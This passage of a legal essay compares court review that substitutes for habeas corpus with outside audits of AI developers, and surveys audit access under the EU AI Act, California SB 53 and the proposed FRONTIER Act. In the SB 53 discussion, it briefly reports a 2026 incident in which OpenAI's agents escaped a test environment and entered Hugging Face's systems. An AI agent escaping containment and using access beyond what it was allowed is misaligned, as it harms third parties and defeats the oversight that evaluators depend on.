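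Three years later, in *Luna v. Holder; Thompson v. Holder* (2011), the same court, the Second Circuit, considered two people who said someone else had made them miss the deadline to petition. Worklis Luna blamed his lawyer, and Tasmann Thompson blamed the government. Law Week (2011) explained that the question was whether a motion to reopen the case made up for the loss of habeas corpus. If the Board of Immigration Appeals grants the motion, it can reissue the removal order, which gives the person a new chance to petition. The court upheld the deadline because this procedure was available. Its decision is hard to reconcile with *Boumediene* unless the Board must grant motions that meet the legal requirements, because Kennedy objected in that case to the Deputy Secretary's freedom to refuse a new tribunal.

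The Supreme Court has since rejected part of the Second Circuit's reasoning. It held in *Riley v. Bondi* (2025) that the 30-day deadline is not jurisdictional, so a court can hear a late petition if the government does not object. The Court was interpreting the statute and did not decide whether the petition is an adequate substitute.

In *Muka et al. v. Baker et al* (2009), the Sixth Circuit rejected two challenges to the replacement of habeas corpus with a petition for review. Merita Muka, her husband and their two children, all from Albania, had lost their asylum case and then a petition for review. They filed for habeas corpus in December 2006, arguing that a visa petition by Merita's brother would eventually allow them to stay. The court rejected their facial challenge, which claimed that the scheme was invalid for everyone, because the petition for review had the same scope as habeas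 corpus. Their as-applied challenge, which claimed that the scheme was invalid in their own circumstances, failed because the government had approved the brother's visa petition almost a year before the immigration judge ruled, so the family could have raised the argument then. The court left open whether someone else's as-applied challenge could succeed.

The Ninth Circuit (2009) used the same test but noted that a petitioner who really objects to how officials used their discretion cannot get review by calling the objection a constitutional claim.

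The Sixth Circuit decided *Muka* nine months after *Boumediene* but did not mention that case. This omission weakens the court's reasoning, because *Boumediene* requires more than a comparison of scope. Like the Guantánamo statutes, the immigration scheme has no general saving clause, and it gives many people with criminal convictions no court review of the facts. The result is probably still defensible, because immigrants first get a hearing before an immigration judge and an appeal to the Board, so the later review has less to compensate for than it did at Guantánamo.

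### Claims outside the Suspension Clause

Whether a substitute is adequate becomes a constitutional question only if the Suspension Clause protects the claim. Vijayakumar Thuraissigiam, a Sri Lankan whom officers stopped 25 yards inside the southern U.S. border, lost because the Clause did not protect his. An asylum officer, a supervisor and an immigration judge all found that he had not shown a credible fear of persecution. He then filed a habeas petition, saying for the first time that he feared persecution for his Tamil ethnicity and political views, and asking for another chance to apply for asylum. The statute allowed courts to review only a few matters in such fast-track cases, and his claim was not among them.

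In *Department of Homeland Security v. Thuraissigiam* (2020), Justice Samuel Alito wrote for five Supreme Court justices that habeas corpus had traditionally been a way to obtain release from unlawful detention. Because Thuraissigiam instead wanted more review of his asylum claim and ultimately permission to stay, his claim was outside the writ as it existed in 1789, and Congress did not have to provide a substitute. Justices Stephen Breyer and Ruth Bader Ginsburg agreed only with the result, and Justices Sonia Sotomayor and Elena Kagan dissented.

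Alito also reinterpreted some of the older immigration cases that Stevens had relied on in *St. Cyr*, saying the courts had been using powers from the habeas statute, not enforcing the Suspension Clause. He distinguished *St. Cyr* itself as a case about people already in the country who were in custody awaiting deportation. This distinction is weak, because St. Cyr also wanted officials to consider him for relief. An AI auditor isn't seeking anyone's release, so someone arguing for AI access can use the courts' reasoning about adequacy but not the constitutional right behind it.

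*Trump v. J.G.G.* (2025) suggests that a claim can belong in habeas corpus even if the detainee doesn't formally ask for release. People facing removal under the Alien Enemies Act, a wartime law, had sued under the general statute on court review of federal agencies. The justices voted 5–4 to lift a trial judge's orders blocking the removals, according to the legal scholar Stephen Vladeck. The majority, as quoted in *Reason*, said the claims belonged in habeas corpus "[r]egardless of whether the detainees formally request release", because success would imply that their confinement and removal were invalid. Sotomayor noted in dissent that both the majority and the government accepted that people were entitled to notice and court review before removal. A few weeks later, in *A.A.R.P. v. Trump*, the Court found that about 24 hours' notice, with no information on how to object, was not enough.

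These rulings concern which procedure detainees must use and whether they have time to use it, not what a substitute for habeas corpus must contain. Another case could raise that question again. Law360's *Khalil Asks Justices To Review His Right To Habeas* reports that Mahmoud Khalil, a former Columbia University student, has asked the Supreme Court to decide whether trial courts can hear constitutional challenges to immigration detention through habeas corpus. The immigration statute postpones court review of questions "arising from" a removal case until there is a final removal order. If that covers challenges to detention, a person might be held until the removal case ends before a court considers whether the detention is constitutional.

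### Five criteria for adequacy

No court has adopted a single list of requirements. The decisions support five criteria, some more firmly than others.

| Criterion | Where it comes from | How firm it is |
|---|---|---|
| The review reaches the contested question | *Boumediene*, quoting *St. Cyr* | The Court called it uncontroversial |
| The reviewer can obtain and use the relevant evidence | *Boumediene* on new evidence; *Hayman* on hearing the prisoner | Using new evidence is a holding for cases like Guantánamo; a general power to obtain evidence is an inference |
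| The reviewer is independent | *Swain* on judges' tenure; *Boumediene* on tribunals run by officials | An inference |
| The reviewer can correct an error | *Boumediene* on the power to order release | The Court called it uncontroversial |
| The review is available in time and not at the discretion of the party reviewed | *Boumediene* on the Deputy Secretary; *Kolkevich* and *Ruiz-Martinez* on expired deadlines | The rule against discretion comes from *Boumediene*; a general rule about time is partly an inference |

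The evidence criterion goes a little beyond what the Court decided. *Boumediene* requires a court with authority "to admit and consider" new evidence that helps the detainee. Kennedy assumed, without deciding, that the appeals court could also consider evidence the government held but had not given the tribunal. Including a power to obtain evidence seems reasonable, because permission to present evidence helps little when the other side holds most of it, as the developer usually does in an AI audit.

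The independence criterion has the weakest support. None of these courts rejected a substitute because the reviewer lacked independence, and the Court in *Swain* accepted judges without life tenure. The criterion is inferred from Kennedy's explanation that a criminal conviction needs less review afterwards partly because the trial court is "disinterested in the outcome". This suggests that the reviewer should have no stake in the result, but it doesn't require any particular form of appointment or funding.

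In *Boumediene*, the Court relied on the six-year delay mainly to decide that detainees did not have to try the appeal before seeking habeas. The decisions on expired deadlines are more relevant to timing. In those cases, two courts refused to count a procedure as a substitute if the deadline for using it had passed before the procedure existed. But both courts thought a further 30 days was enough, so the standard they set is low.

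How strictly each criterion applies depends on the earlier process. The Court required that Guantánamo detainees be able to present new evidence because the tribunals were so likely to get the facts wrong, and it said that a narrower review might be enough after a full and fair hearing. By the same reasoning, an outside auditor would need less access to a developer's AI models if the developer's internal testing was thorough and open to challenge.

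## Questions of law, questions of fact and the Limited Review Provision

Congress's 2005 substitute for habeas corpus divides court review by type of question. Under the Limited Review Provision, courts can correct an official who misreads the law. A 2020 ruling made clear that they can also correct one who reads the law properly but misapplies it. They can't correct factual errors. An AI audit with the same limits could examine how a developer interprets and applies its safety policy, but not whether its test results are accurate.

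### What the Provision restores and what it leaves out

Section 1252 of Title 8 generally lets appeals courts review removal orders, but it also takes away much of that power. Subparagraph (B) bars review of decisions on discretionary relief, which officials may refuse even to people who qualify for it. Subparagraph (C) bars review of removal orders against people with certain criminal convictions, such as St. Cyr. Under the Limited Review Provision, subparagraph (D), neither bar precludes review of "constitutional claims or questions of law raised upon a petition for review". The Provision also overrides bars elsewhere in the immigration statute, but not the other bars in section 1252, so it does not cover fast-track removals at the border.

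Even on a question of law, the appeals court must decide on the record of the immigration proceedings and can't order anyone to take more evidence. Where neither bar applies, the court can also review findings of fact, but those findings stand "unless any reasonable adjudicator would be compelled to conclude to the contrary". Most people therefore find it very hard to overturn an official's findings of fact, and people subject to either bar can't challenge those findings in the appeals court.

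Congress made an exception for people who say they are US nationals, a group that includes all citizens. If the facts about someone's nationality are genuinely disputed, the appeals court must send the case to a trial court for a new hearing. Congress evidently thought courts could find facts in removal cases, and it reserved that power for a question where a mistake could mean deporting a citizen.

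### Why "questions of law" includes applying the law

Many disputes are about whether settled facts meet a legal standard, rather than what a rule means or what happened. The Limited Review Provision doesn't mention these mixed questions in its text, so the Supreme Court had to decide in *Guerrero-Lasprilla v. Barr* (2020) whether the Provision covers them.

Pedro Pablo Guerrero-Lasprilla and Ruben Ovalles both committed drug crimes while living in the United States. An immigration judge ordered Guerrero-Lasprilla's removal in 1998. The Board of Immigration Appeals reversed an immigration judge and ordered Ovalles's removal in 2004. Both men left the country. Years later, new rulings made them eligible to ask for discretionary relief, but they first had to have their cases reopened, and requests to reopen were due within 90 days of the removal order. They asked to reopen their cases in 2016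 and 2017.

They relied on equitable tolling, a doctrine that excuses lateness if a person pursued his rights diligently and something extraordinary prevented him from filing on time. Their appeals court, the Fifth Circuit, did not accept until 2016 that the doctrine could extend the 90-day limit. Guerrero-Lasprilla filed one month after that decision and Ovalles eight months after. The Board found that neither had been diligent. The Fifth Circuit said diligence was a factual question, which it had no power to review. The men replied that nobody disputed what they had done or when, only whether it counted as diligence.

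The Supreme Court ruled for them 7–2. Justice Breyer pointed out that judges often treat applying a standard to agreed facts as a legal question, as when they assume everything in a complaint is true and ask whether it amounts to a valid claim. "Questions of law" could therefore include mixed questions, and the presumption in favour of court review, which had also helped St. Cyr, was a reason to read it that way. Breyer found support in a neighbouring clause that channels "all questions of law and fact", including the "application" of statutes, into a single petition. Congress had evidently not thought it needed a separate label for mixed questions.

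He also argued from history. In some of the English habeas cases cited in *St. Cyr*, officials had misapplied a standard to particular facts rather than misread a statute. Several appeals courts had then reviewed mixed questions in habeas cases. If Congress wanted the Provision to be an adequate substitute for that review, it must have meant the Provision to cover mixed questions.

Breyer warned that the Board could otherwise state the right standard, apply it in a way that contradicted settled law, and escape review "irrespective of how mistaken that application might be". The government had suggested at oral argument that courts might still review some categories of application, such as whether being in a coma always, sometimes or never excuses a late filing. Breyer found the basis for this suggestion unclear. The Court did not decide whether either man had been diligent, and sent both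 cases back to the Fifth Circuit.

Justice Thomas, joined by Justice Alito in most of his dissent, thought the Provision did not cover mixed questions. He wrote that the Court had treated questions of law, questions of fact and mixed questions as three separate categories for more than a century, and that Congress had named only the first. He also argued from the statute's structure that subparagraph (C) is a broad bar and the Provision a narrow exception to it. If the exception covered every mixed question, it "would all but swallow the rule", because the bar would apply only to pure questions of fact, which the deferential standard already made almost unreviewable. He agreed that his reading created a serious barrier to review, but took this as evidence of what Congress wanted.

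Thomas also noted that *St. Cyr* involved a pure question of law, so the Court's remark about misapplied statutes went beyond what it needed to decide, which is a fair objection to relying on that one sentence. The negotiators' report on the 2005 act doesn't settle the matter. Breyer quoted its statement that the changes "would not change the scope of review that criminal aliens currently receive", which favours him if the negotiators had the recent habeas rulings in mind. But the same report described the purpose as review of "constitutional and statutory-construction questions, not discretionary or factual questions", which seems closer to Thomas's view. Breyer's practical argument seems stronger than either side's use of the history, because a right to have officials quote the law correctly is worth little if they can then ignore it.

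### Factual errors and deferential review

Thomas's prediction that almost nothing would remain of the bars was too strong. In *Patel v. Garland* (2022), the U.S. Supreme Court used the bar on reviewing discretionary relief to exclude a dispute that might otherwise have been winnable.

Pankajkumar Patel, who had entered the country illegally, applied to become a lawful permanent resident. While he waited, he applied for a Georgia driving licence and ticked a box falsely stating that he was a US citizen. Under the Board's interpretation of the statute, this disqualified him only if he had meant to gain something by it. Patel said it was a mistake. The immigration judge found him evasive, noted that he had not put his immigration number on the form, although he claimed he had, and concluded that he had lied. Patel replied that he had no reason to lie, because Georgia would have given him a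 licence without citizenship.

Patel and the government agreed that courts could review these findings, so the Supreme Court appointed a lawyer to argue that they couldn't, and she won 5–4. Justice Barrett held that subparagraph (B), which covers "any judgment regarding the granting of relief", includes the findings of fact behind the judgment, and that the Provision restored review only of legal and constitutional questions. Patel could not even argue that every reasonable judge would have believed him. Justice Gorsuch wrote in dissent that an agency could now make an obvious factual error that leads to someone's removal, and "nothing can be done about it".

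Barrett accepted that courts could have reviewed the same findings if the government had used the false statement as its ground for removing Patel. She thought Congress had chosen to give people asking for a favour less protection than people defending themselves against removal. The burden of proof follows the same pattern, since the government must prove by clear and convincing evidence that someone is removable, while someone who wants relief must prove that he qualifies.

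The U.S. Supreme Court returned to mixed questions in *Wilkinson v. Garland* (2024). Situ Kamu Wilkinson, from Trinidad and Tobago, had overstayed a tourist visa. He could ask to stay if his removal would cause "exceptional and extremely unusual hardship" to his seven-year-old son, a US citizen with severe asthma. The immigration judge believed all the witnesses but decided that the hardship was not beyond what a child normally suffers when a parent is deported. Justice Sotomayor, writing for five justices, held that whether the hardship met the standard was a mixed question and so reviewable, even though answering it required close attention to the facts. Courts still could not review the findings on whether Wilkinson was credible, how serious the boy's condition was or how much money Wilkinson provided. If he qualified, the later decision on whether to let him stay would also be unreviewable.

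Sotomayor added that review of such a heavily factual question is deferential. Justice Jackson agreed only with the result. She felt bound by *Guerrero-Lasprilla* but doubted that Congress had meant the exception to be so broad. If it had, she wrote, it "went through an awful lot to achieve relatively little". Chief Justice Roberts, who had joined Breyer's opinion in 2020, dissented because he thought the majority was stretching that opinion.

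The U.S. Supreme Court returned to deference in *Urias-Orellana v. Bondi* (2026), a unanimous decision by Justice Jackson. Douglas Humberto Urias-Orellana had fled El Salvador with his family after a hitman shot two of his half-brothers and vowed to kill the rest of the family. The immigration judge believed him but concluded that what he had experienced was not "persecution", the legal standard for asylum. The Court held that this conclusion, like the underlying findings of fact, must stand unless any reasonable adjudicator would be compelled to disagree. It explained that *Guerrero-Lasprilla* and *Wilkinson* had settled whether a court may review a mixed question, which is a separate issue from how closely the court reviews it.

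A week after the 2020 ruling, the American Immigration Council wrote in a practice advisory that courts would review mixed questions *de novo*, deciding them afresh. That was wrong, at least for persecution. Breyer's warning about misapplied standards has therefore lost some force in practice. An official can't escape review by stating the right standard, but a court can still uphold a decision that misapplies it if a reasonable person could have reached the same result.

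*Urias-Orellana* also contains a mistake about the Provision's origin. Jackson listed it among changes made by the Illegal Immigration Reform and Immigrant Responsibility Act of 1996, which she said tended to restrict review. The notes in the U.S. Code show that Congress added it in 2005, while restoring some review in response to *St. Cyr*. The mistake probably didn't affect the result, because her main argument rested on a 1992 precedent.

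Congress doesn't always leave questions of law open to judicial review. UC Davis School of Law's *Immigration in the Supreme Court, 2025 Term* describes *Mullin v. Doe*, a June 2026 decision about ending temporary protected status for Syrians and Haitians. Six justices held that the separate statute governing that programme "plainly bars" claims not based on the Constitution. The plaintiffs wanted to keep a legal status, not to get out of custody. Auditors aren't in custody either, so the Provision is a generous model for them in one respect, because it guarantees an answer to legal questions that Congress can apparently bar courts from hearing in other settings.

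### Three questions about a weapons policy

An example shows what these limits would mean for an AI audit. Suppose a developer's policy bars it from releasing any model that gives "serious help" to someone trying to make a weapon of mass destruction. Its staff give two groups of volunteers a planning exercise with a harmless stand-in for the weapon. One group can use the new model and a search engine, and the other can use only the search engine. Graders score the plans out of 100, and the average is 52 with the model and 40 without it. The developer decides that this difference is not serious help and releases the model.

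| Question for the auditor | Legal counterpart | Could the auditor ask it under limits copied from the Provision? |
|---|---|---|
| What does "serious help" mean? | Question of law, as in *St. Cyr* | Yes |
| Does a rise from 40 to 52 count as serious help? | Mixed question, as in *Guerrero-Lasprilla* and *Wilkinson* | Yes, perhaps with deference to the developer |
| Are 40 and 52 the right numbers? | Question of fact, as in *Patel* | No |

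To answer the first question, the auditor has to interpret the policy. The policy might require comparing the model with a search engine, or with AI models that people can already use. It might concern the average user, or the few who would benefit most. A developer that quietly chose the most convenient reading would make the kind of error that St. Cyr accused the Attorney General of making.

Breyer's warning applies to the second question. If the auditor could only check the definition, the developer could adopt a strict one and then declare that no result ever met it. Letting the auditor apply the definition to the agreed scores prevents this. But if the auditor also had to defer as courts do under *Urias-Orellana*, it could object only if every reasonable person would call a 12-point gain serious, which would rarely happen because "serious" is so vague.

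Neither question requires access to the model. An auditor could answer both from the policy, any guidance on interpreting it and an honest summary of the results, so a right to ask only these two questions is mostly a right to see those documents. If the developer published them, any reader could do the same work.

The third question covers everything that could have gone wrong in producing the scores. The volunteers may have lacked the time or skill to get much out of the model. The graders may have known which plans came from which group. Staff may have tested a version that refuses dangerous requests, although a determined user could get around the refusals. They may also have left out an earlier trial with a worse result. Reading the policy more carefully won't reveal any of this, so the auditor might need to repeat the exercise, test a version with fewer safeguards, or read the logs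 and talk to the people who ran the trial.

Most audit work involves questions of fact, including reproducing a company's own tests, checking for undisclosed training and searching training datasets. A limit copied from the Provision would rule out all of this work, as would the rule confining appeals courts to the existing record.

Current practice doesn't match the Provision's limits, though. An auditor with black-box access can put its own questions to the model and gather new evidence about the facts, which is part of the third question and something an appeals court reviewing a removal order can't do. But the same auditor may never see the developer's internal results, which it needs to answer the second question, whether the developer applied its policy correctly.

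The line between the second and third questions is also easy to move. In *Wilkinson*, a court could review the seriousness of the boy's hardship, which was a mixed question, but not the seriousness of his illness, which was a finding of fact. Both require someone to judge how bad something is. A developer that wanted to avoid scrutiny could record "the model gave no serious help" as a test result instead of reporting the two scores. Unless the rules required the raw scores, the developer's wording would determine what the auditor could examine.

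### Why the earlier hearing matters

Patel had already had a hearing when a court refused to review the facts of his case. An immigration judge heard his testimony, compared it with the documents and gave reasons, and Patel could appeal to the Board. Wilkinson called witnesses at his hearing, and the government tried and failed to discredit him. The U.S. Supreme Court noted in Wilkinson's case that an immigration judge must create an extensive record with detailed findings. Later review of a mixed question depends on that record, because a court can apply a legal standard to settled facts only after someone has properly settled them.

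Immigration judges are not fully independent. They work for the Justice Department and exercise the Attorney General's authority, as the U.S. Supreme Court explained in *Patel*. But the Department of Homeland Security brings the removal case, so the judge deciding the facts at least works for a different department.

In the weapons example, the developer's staff design the exercise, recruit the volunteers, score the plans and write the summary. Their employer then decides whether to release a product it wants to sell. No one is assigned to challenge the evidence, and no neutral person finds the facts. The staff may be careful and honest, and they probably know the model better than any outsider. That is a reason to take their results seriously, but it doesn't replace a hearing at which someone with opposing interests can test those results.

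*Boumediene* is therefore a closer model than the Provision. The Court there required more review of the facts because the earlier tribunals were so weak. By its reasoning, an auditor should be able to assess whether the developer's evidence supports its conclusion, and to bring in evidence that the developer missed or left out. The auditor would need some way to test the AI model as well as read about it, but wouldn't need to repeat every experiment.

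Another reason to defer less to a developer than to an immigration judge is that someone with suitable access can usually rerun a test of an AI model. Judges who review a transcript can't recreate the testimony, so they often trust the person who watched it. A rerun test may give different results, and a trial with volunteers is expensive to repeat, but the original testers have no special view of the facts that later testers can't get.

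Full review of the facts could be slow, and a developer might face months of argument over minor measurements. One compromise would be to follow the nationality exception. In removal cases, Congress allowed only deferential review, or none, of most findings, but required a new hearing when a disputed fact decided whether someone was a US national. An audit rule could likewise let outsiders retest only the results on which a release decision depends, which in the example would be the two scores. A developer could reduce the need even for this retesting by having an independent body run the original trial and keep a complete record. The facts would then have received something like a hearing, and it would be easier to defend limiting later auditors to the first two questions.

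## Whether outside access to AI models is a right that can be taken away

Premise 2 of the argument is that outside access to AI models is relevantly like protected review. Unlike a court, which can order a jailer to justify a detention, an AI auditor usually can't order a developer to do anything, so it may seem odd to speak of taking the auditor's review away. The premise faces three objections: most developers are private companies, most access began as a favour, and auditors act for other people. Each objection has a decent reply, but the replies support new law better than they support any claim under existing law.

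### Private developers and the Suspension Clause

The Suspension Clause appears in a list of things Congress may not do. Like most of the US Constitution, it restrains the government and not private parties, a limit lawyers call the state action doctrine. If a company ends an evaluator's access, the evaluator may have a claim under a contract but has none under the Constitution.

Courts sometimes treat a private body as part of the government, for example if it does something that only governments have traditionally done, such as running an election, or if officials compel its conduct. These exceptions are narrow. In *Manhattan Community Access Corp. v. Halleck* (2019), the Supreme Court held 5–4 that the First Amendment did not bind a private non-profit that ran Manhattan's public-access television channels, even though New York City had chosen it to run them and state rules governed how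 it did so. Governments have never had a monopoly on building AI models, so developers don't fit the first exception either.

Judges' power to enforce the old writ of habeas corpus against private masters came from the common law and later from statutes. The Suspension Clause only stops the government from taking such power away. One could argue from this history that the idea that a custodian must answer to an outsider is wider than the Clause, and could sensibly apply to a company that controls something dangerous. But a legislature would first have to give someone a right to examine AI models before a later legislature could take it away, as Congress seemed to do with habeas in 1996.

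*Boumediene* suggests another reply, based on a structural reading of the Clause. Justice Kennedy treated habeas corpus as both a personal right of the prisoner and a way to preserve the courts' power to check the executive. He wrote of the courts' "duty and authority" to "call the jailer to account". The government argued that the Clause did not reach the detainees at Guantánamo because the United States held the base under a lease that left formal sovereignty with Cuba. Kennedy answered that the Clause's scope must not be "subject to manipulation by those whose power it is designed to restrain".

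His worry applies quite well to AI developers. A developer often chooses the auditor, writes the contract and decides which version of the model the auditor sees. If a law covered only models sold to the public, a developer could avoid it by keeping its strongest model for internal use, much as the government hoped to avoid habeas corpus by holding prisoners in Cuba.

Kennedy wanted to protect the separation of powers within a government that can lock people up. A company has no such power, and courts and regulators can already act against it under ordinary law. The Supreme Court has also moved away from this structural reading of habeas corpus. In *Thuraissigiam*, Justice Alito relied on the writ's historical use as a way to secure release from custody, which leaves less room for arguments about checking power in general. The structural reading therefore gives legislators a reason to want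 outside checks on developers, but auditors cannot base a legal claim on it.

### Access as a favour

Habeas corpus was a centuries-old right when Congress restricted it. Brundage and colleagues found that access to AI models beyond what the public gets has mostly come from confidential contracts. That access ends when the contract does, so a developer that declines to renew, whether for good or bad reasons, hasn't abolished anyone's right.

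Favours and rights were less distinct in *St. Cyr* than this objection implies. St. Cyr was also asking for a favour, yet the Court protected his chance to have officials consider his request under the correct rules.

A developer's published safety policy could have a similar effect. Suppose the policy promises outside testing before each major release, and a statute requires the developer to follow its own policy. The developer chose to make the promise, but it can't then quietly skip the testing. California already has a statute of this kind.

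This reply covers only what the developer has promised in public. It doesn't help an evaluator who had eight weeks with one model and gets three with the next, under contracts that nobody else has read. Without a statute or a published promise, there is no baseline for measuring that loss.

### Whom the auditor acts for

Habeas corpus protects the person in custody. Someone else can file as the prisoner's "next friend", but under *Whitmore v. Arkansas* (1990) the friend must explain why the prisoner can't act alone and must be truly dedicated to the prisoner's interests. An auditor acts, at best, for customers or the public, who didn't choose the auditor and may not know an audit is happening. The developer often pays for the audit.

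Outsiders seeking to inspect something on the public's behalf have fared poorly in court even when the government controlled it. In *Houchins v. KQED* (1978), a broadcaster wanted to film inside a California county jail after a prisoner's suicide. The sheriff refused, then started monthly public tours that skipped the area where the worst abuses had allegedly happened and allowed no cameras. The Supreme Court ruled 4–3 for the sheriff because the Constitution gave the press no more right to enter the jail than anyone else had. An auditor who wants to enter a private company has a weaker case than the broadcaster did.

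A better reply is that the auditor resembles the judge rather than the prisoner. The developer has control, the public bears the risk, and the auditor reviews what the developer does. A judge is useful in a habeas case because the judge has no personal stake in it. On the structural reading, in 1996 and 2006 Congress threatened judges' power to review detentions, and a developer that restricts an auditor's access similarly limits a reviewer's power.

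This answers the objection about whose interests are at stake, but it leaves open who would authorize a review and who could enforce it. Judges get their authority from law, and someone has to bring them a case. The public has no general procedure for starting an audit, and US courts rarely let a person sue over a small risk that everyone shares. A right of access therefore needs a statute that names the reviewer and someone who can enforce the reviewer's access.

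### Who has a right of access in December 2026

Several laws and proposals do some of this. The EU AI Act became law in 2024, and in 2025 the European Commission published a voluntary Code of Practice to help developers of general-purpose models comply with it. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act regulate developers of the largest models. The *FRONTIER Act* (H.R. 9925), a 2026 U.S. House bill, would create federal audits. In September 2026, six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. "Super Intelligence" is the Trump administration's new term for AI.

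| Instrument | Who gets access | To what | Who can enforce it |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | The Commission's AI Office and experts it appoints | Documents, and the model through an API or other technical means, including source code | The Commission, with fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| EU Code of Practice (voluntary) | Qualified independent evaluators | The most capable version of the model, the version with the fewest safeguards, and the model's written reasoning | The Commission, indirectly |
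| California SB 53 | No auditor by right | The published safety policy and summaries of risk assessments | The state attorney general, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation |
| New York RAISE Act (effective January 2027) | No auditor by right | Similar published documents | The state attorney general, with penalties of up to $1 million, or $3 million for repeat violations |
| FRONTIER Act (not law) | An outside auditor and, at the largest developers, a licensed verifier | Materials, records, staff and systems "reasonably necessary" for the work | The US Attorney General and participating state attorneys general |
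| White House Accord (voluntary) | An external auditor that the company appoints | The company's safety controls | Nobody |

The AI Act's evaluation power comes closest to a legal right to examine a model. The AI Office can use it if a developer's documents don't settle whether the developer is complying, or to investigate risks that could affect the whole EU. The Act set August 2, 2026 as the date from which the Commission could fine developers of general-purpose models, including for refusing access for an evaluation. The evaluation provision mentions source code but not weights, so an official who wanted the weights would have to argue that they fall under "further appropriate technical means and tools". Independent experts get access under this power only if the Commission appoints them.

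The Code of Practice covers independent evaluators in more detail. Signatories agree to bring them in for models that pose serious risks, unless the model is similar to one already shown to be safe or the developer looked early and found no qualified evaluator. The second exception could be important because there are so few evaluators. Companies can sign the Code to demonstrate compliance with the Act, so ignoring it could cause a company trouble with the Commission. But an evaluator whom the company turns away still can't sue under the Code.

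California's SB 53 has been in force since January 2026. It requires a large developer to publish a safety policy that includes its approach to using third parties, to follow that policy, and to report how far third parties took part in assessing each new model. If the developer materially changes the policy, it must publish the new version with a justification within 30 days. The developer can therefore promise little outside testing, but it can't silently break a promise it has made. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026) reports that the law's narrow definition of a "critical safety incident" did not cover the 2026 breach in which OpenAI's agents escaped a test environment and got into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. New York amended its RAISE Act to follow California's approach more closely.

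Goyal and colleagues also list New York City among the places with recent laws on audits or related assessments. The city's law requires employers to get an independent bias audit of automated hiring tools, so the duty falls on the tool's user, not the developer of the underlying model. ABC News' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026) reported in June that states were increasingly regulating AI, six months after the president warned them not to.

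The White House Accord has the weakest legal force. As Kanchwala (2026) notes in *Which Tech Leaders Signed The Voluntary Super Intelligence Accord*, it creates no legally binding rules. A company that changes its mind therefore breaks no law. Basu (2026) reports in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed the one-page document, which Trump called "morally binding". According to Deutscher (2026), in *Prominent tech CEOs sign voluntary White House AI safety accord*, it calls for each developer to appoint an external auditor to check that its safety controls work, and for an independent board committee to review the auditor's reports. The Accord is a bit more specific than the commitments that seven companies made to President Biden in 2023, because it states who appoints the auditor. The earlier commitments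 called for third-party oversight, but O'Brien and Miller reported that they didn't identify who would do the auditing or hold the companies accountable.

### The FRONTIER Act's two audits

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the FRONTIER Act with four co-sponsors. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) records that the bill went to two House committees on July 23, 2026. It would create two kinds of outside review, each for developers of a different size.

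The first is an annual compliance audit. It would apply to developers of very large models if, over the previous three years, they had taken in more than $50 million and spent at least $1 billion on AI development. The auditor would check whether the developer had substantially followed its own published safety policy. The developer would choose and pay the auditor, but neither could have a financial interest in the other, and the fee couldn't depend on the result. The auditor would get "timely access" to whatever was reasonably necessary, though the developer could require the auditor to work on the developer's premises and take no copies.

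The second applies only to developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over the same period. They would have to hire a verification organisation licensed by the Commerce Department as independent of the industry. It would assess both whether the safety policy was good enough and whether the developer had followed it, and would report at least every six months. It would also assess risks from models used only internally, so a developer couldn't avoid review by holding back a release. Security rules would have to be "narrowly tailored" to protect trade secrets and confidential business information.

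Both audits could examine facts as well as the wording of a policy, which makes them broader than review under the Limited Review Provision. The verifier's report would go to the government and the developer at the same time, so the developer couldn't suppress it. A developer that refused access could face a penalty of up to $1 million a day, and a court could order it to comply. But the verifier couldn't bring that case itself. It would have to refer the matter to the US Attorney General, or to state attorneys general who had opted in, and rely on one of them to act.

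The bill doesn't specify whether "systems" and "all other information reasonably necessary" include the weights. A verifier could argue that it needs them, and the Commerce Department could settle the question when it sets minimum requirements for assessments. Until then, the developer would initially decide whether to provide them.

Biometric Update described an earlier, tougher bill from 2025 that would have required developers to join a federal testing programme before deploying advanced models, with penalties of at least $1 million a day. The government would have been the main examiner, with independent assessors brought in where feasible.

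### Preemption of state laws

Preemption, in which federal law overrides state law, is the nearest real counterpart to jurisdiction stripping, because a government would use a statute to take away another public body's power to require outside review. This answers the state action objection, which remains unanswered in most disputes over audit access.

Section 9 of the FRONTIER Act would bar states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in three areas: transparency about catastrophic risk, outside audits of that risk, and incident reporting. The ban expressly covers state rules that make developers give auditors "access to an AI model, model weights, training data, source code". The bill mentions weights when it limits the states' power to require access, but not when it grants access to federal auditors. A reader guided by *St. Cyr* would notice that the bill is clearer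 about the state access rules it removes than about the federal access that would replace them.

The Office of Congressman Jay Obernolte presents the bill as a uniform national standard that would prevent a patchwork of state rules. As far as the largest developers are concerned, replacing state rules with the bill would probably be a good exchange, since SB 53 and the RAISE Act give no auditor a right to enter. It would be worse in two other respects.

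The preemption covers more developers than the audits do. A company that had spent $900 million on AI development over three years wouldn't need a federal audit, yet a state couldn't require one to address catastrophic risk. Perhaps few such companies are dangerous today, but training methods are getting more efficient, and the bill lets officials raise the spending and revenue thresholds but not lower them.

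The other problem is timing. Section 9 has no start date of its own, so it would presumably take effect when the bill became law, but the first compliance audits wouldn't be due until a year later. The duty to hire a verifier would begin at least a year after the Commerce Department licensed the first one with room for clients, and the bill sets no deadline for that licence. The Third Circuit closed a smaller gap of this kind by giving Kolkevich extra time to file, but no similar constitutional argument would let a court keep state audit rules in force until the federal ones began.

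The US Constitution makes valid federal law supreme over state law, but it doesn't require Congress to replace the state laws it displaces. When Congress deregulated airline fares in 1978, it barred states from regulating them so that the market would set prices. The Suspension Clause is unusual because it protects a particular kind of review, habeas corpus, by name, and no clause does the same for audits, product testing or state safety rules.

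The clear-statement part of *St. Cyr* does have a rough counterpart here. Courts have often presumed that Congress doesn't mean to displace the states' traditional powers unless it makes that purpose clear. But the Supreme Court declined to apply this presumption in *Puerto Rico v. Franklin California Tax-Free Trust* (2016), because the statute there had an express preemption clause. Section 9 is also an express preemption clause, so the presumption might not help much with its ambiguities, such as whether "new" obligations are only those that states adopt after the bill passes or also include the parts of existing laws that go beyond federal requirements.

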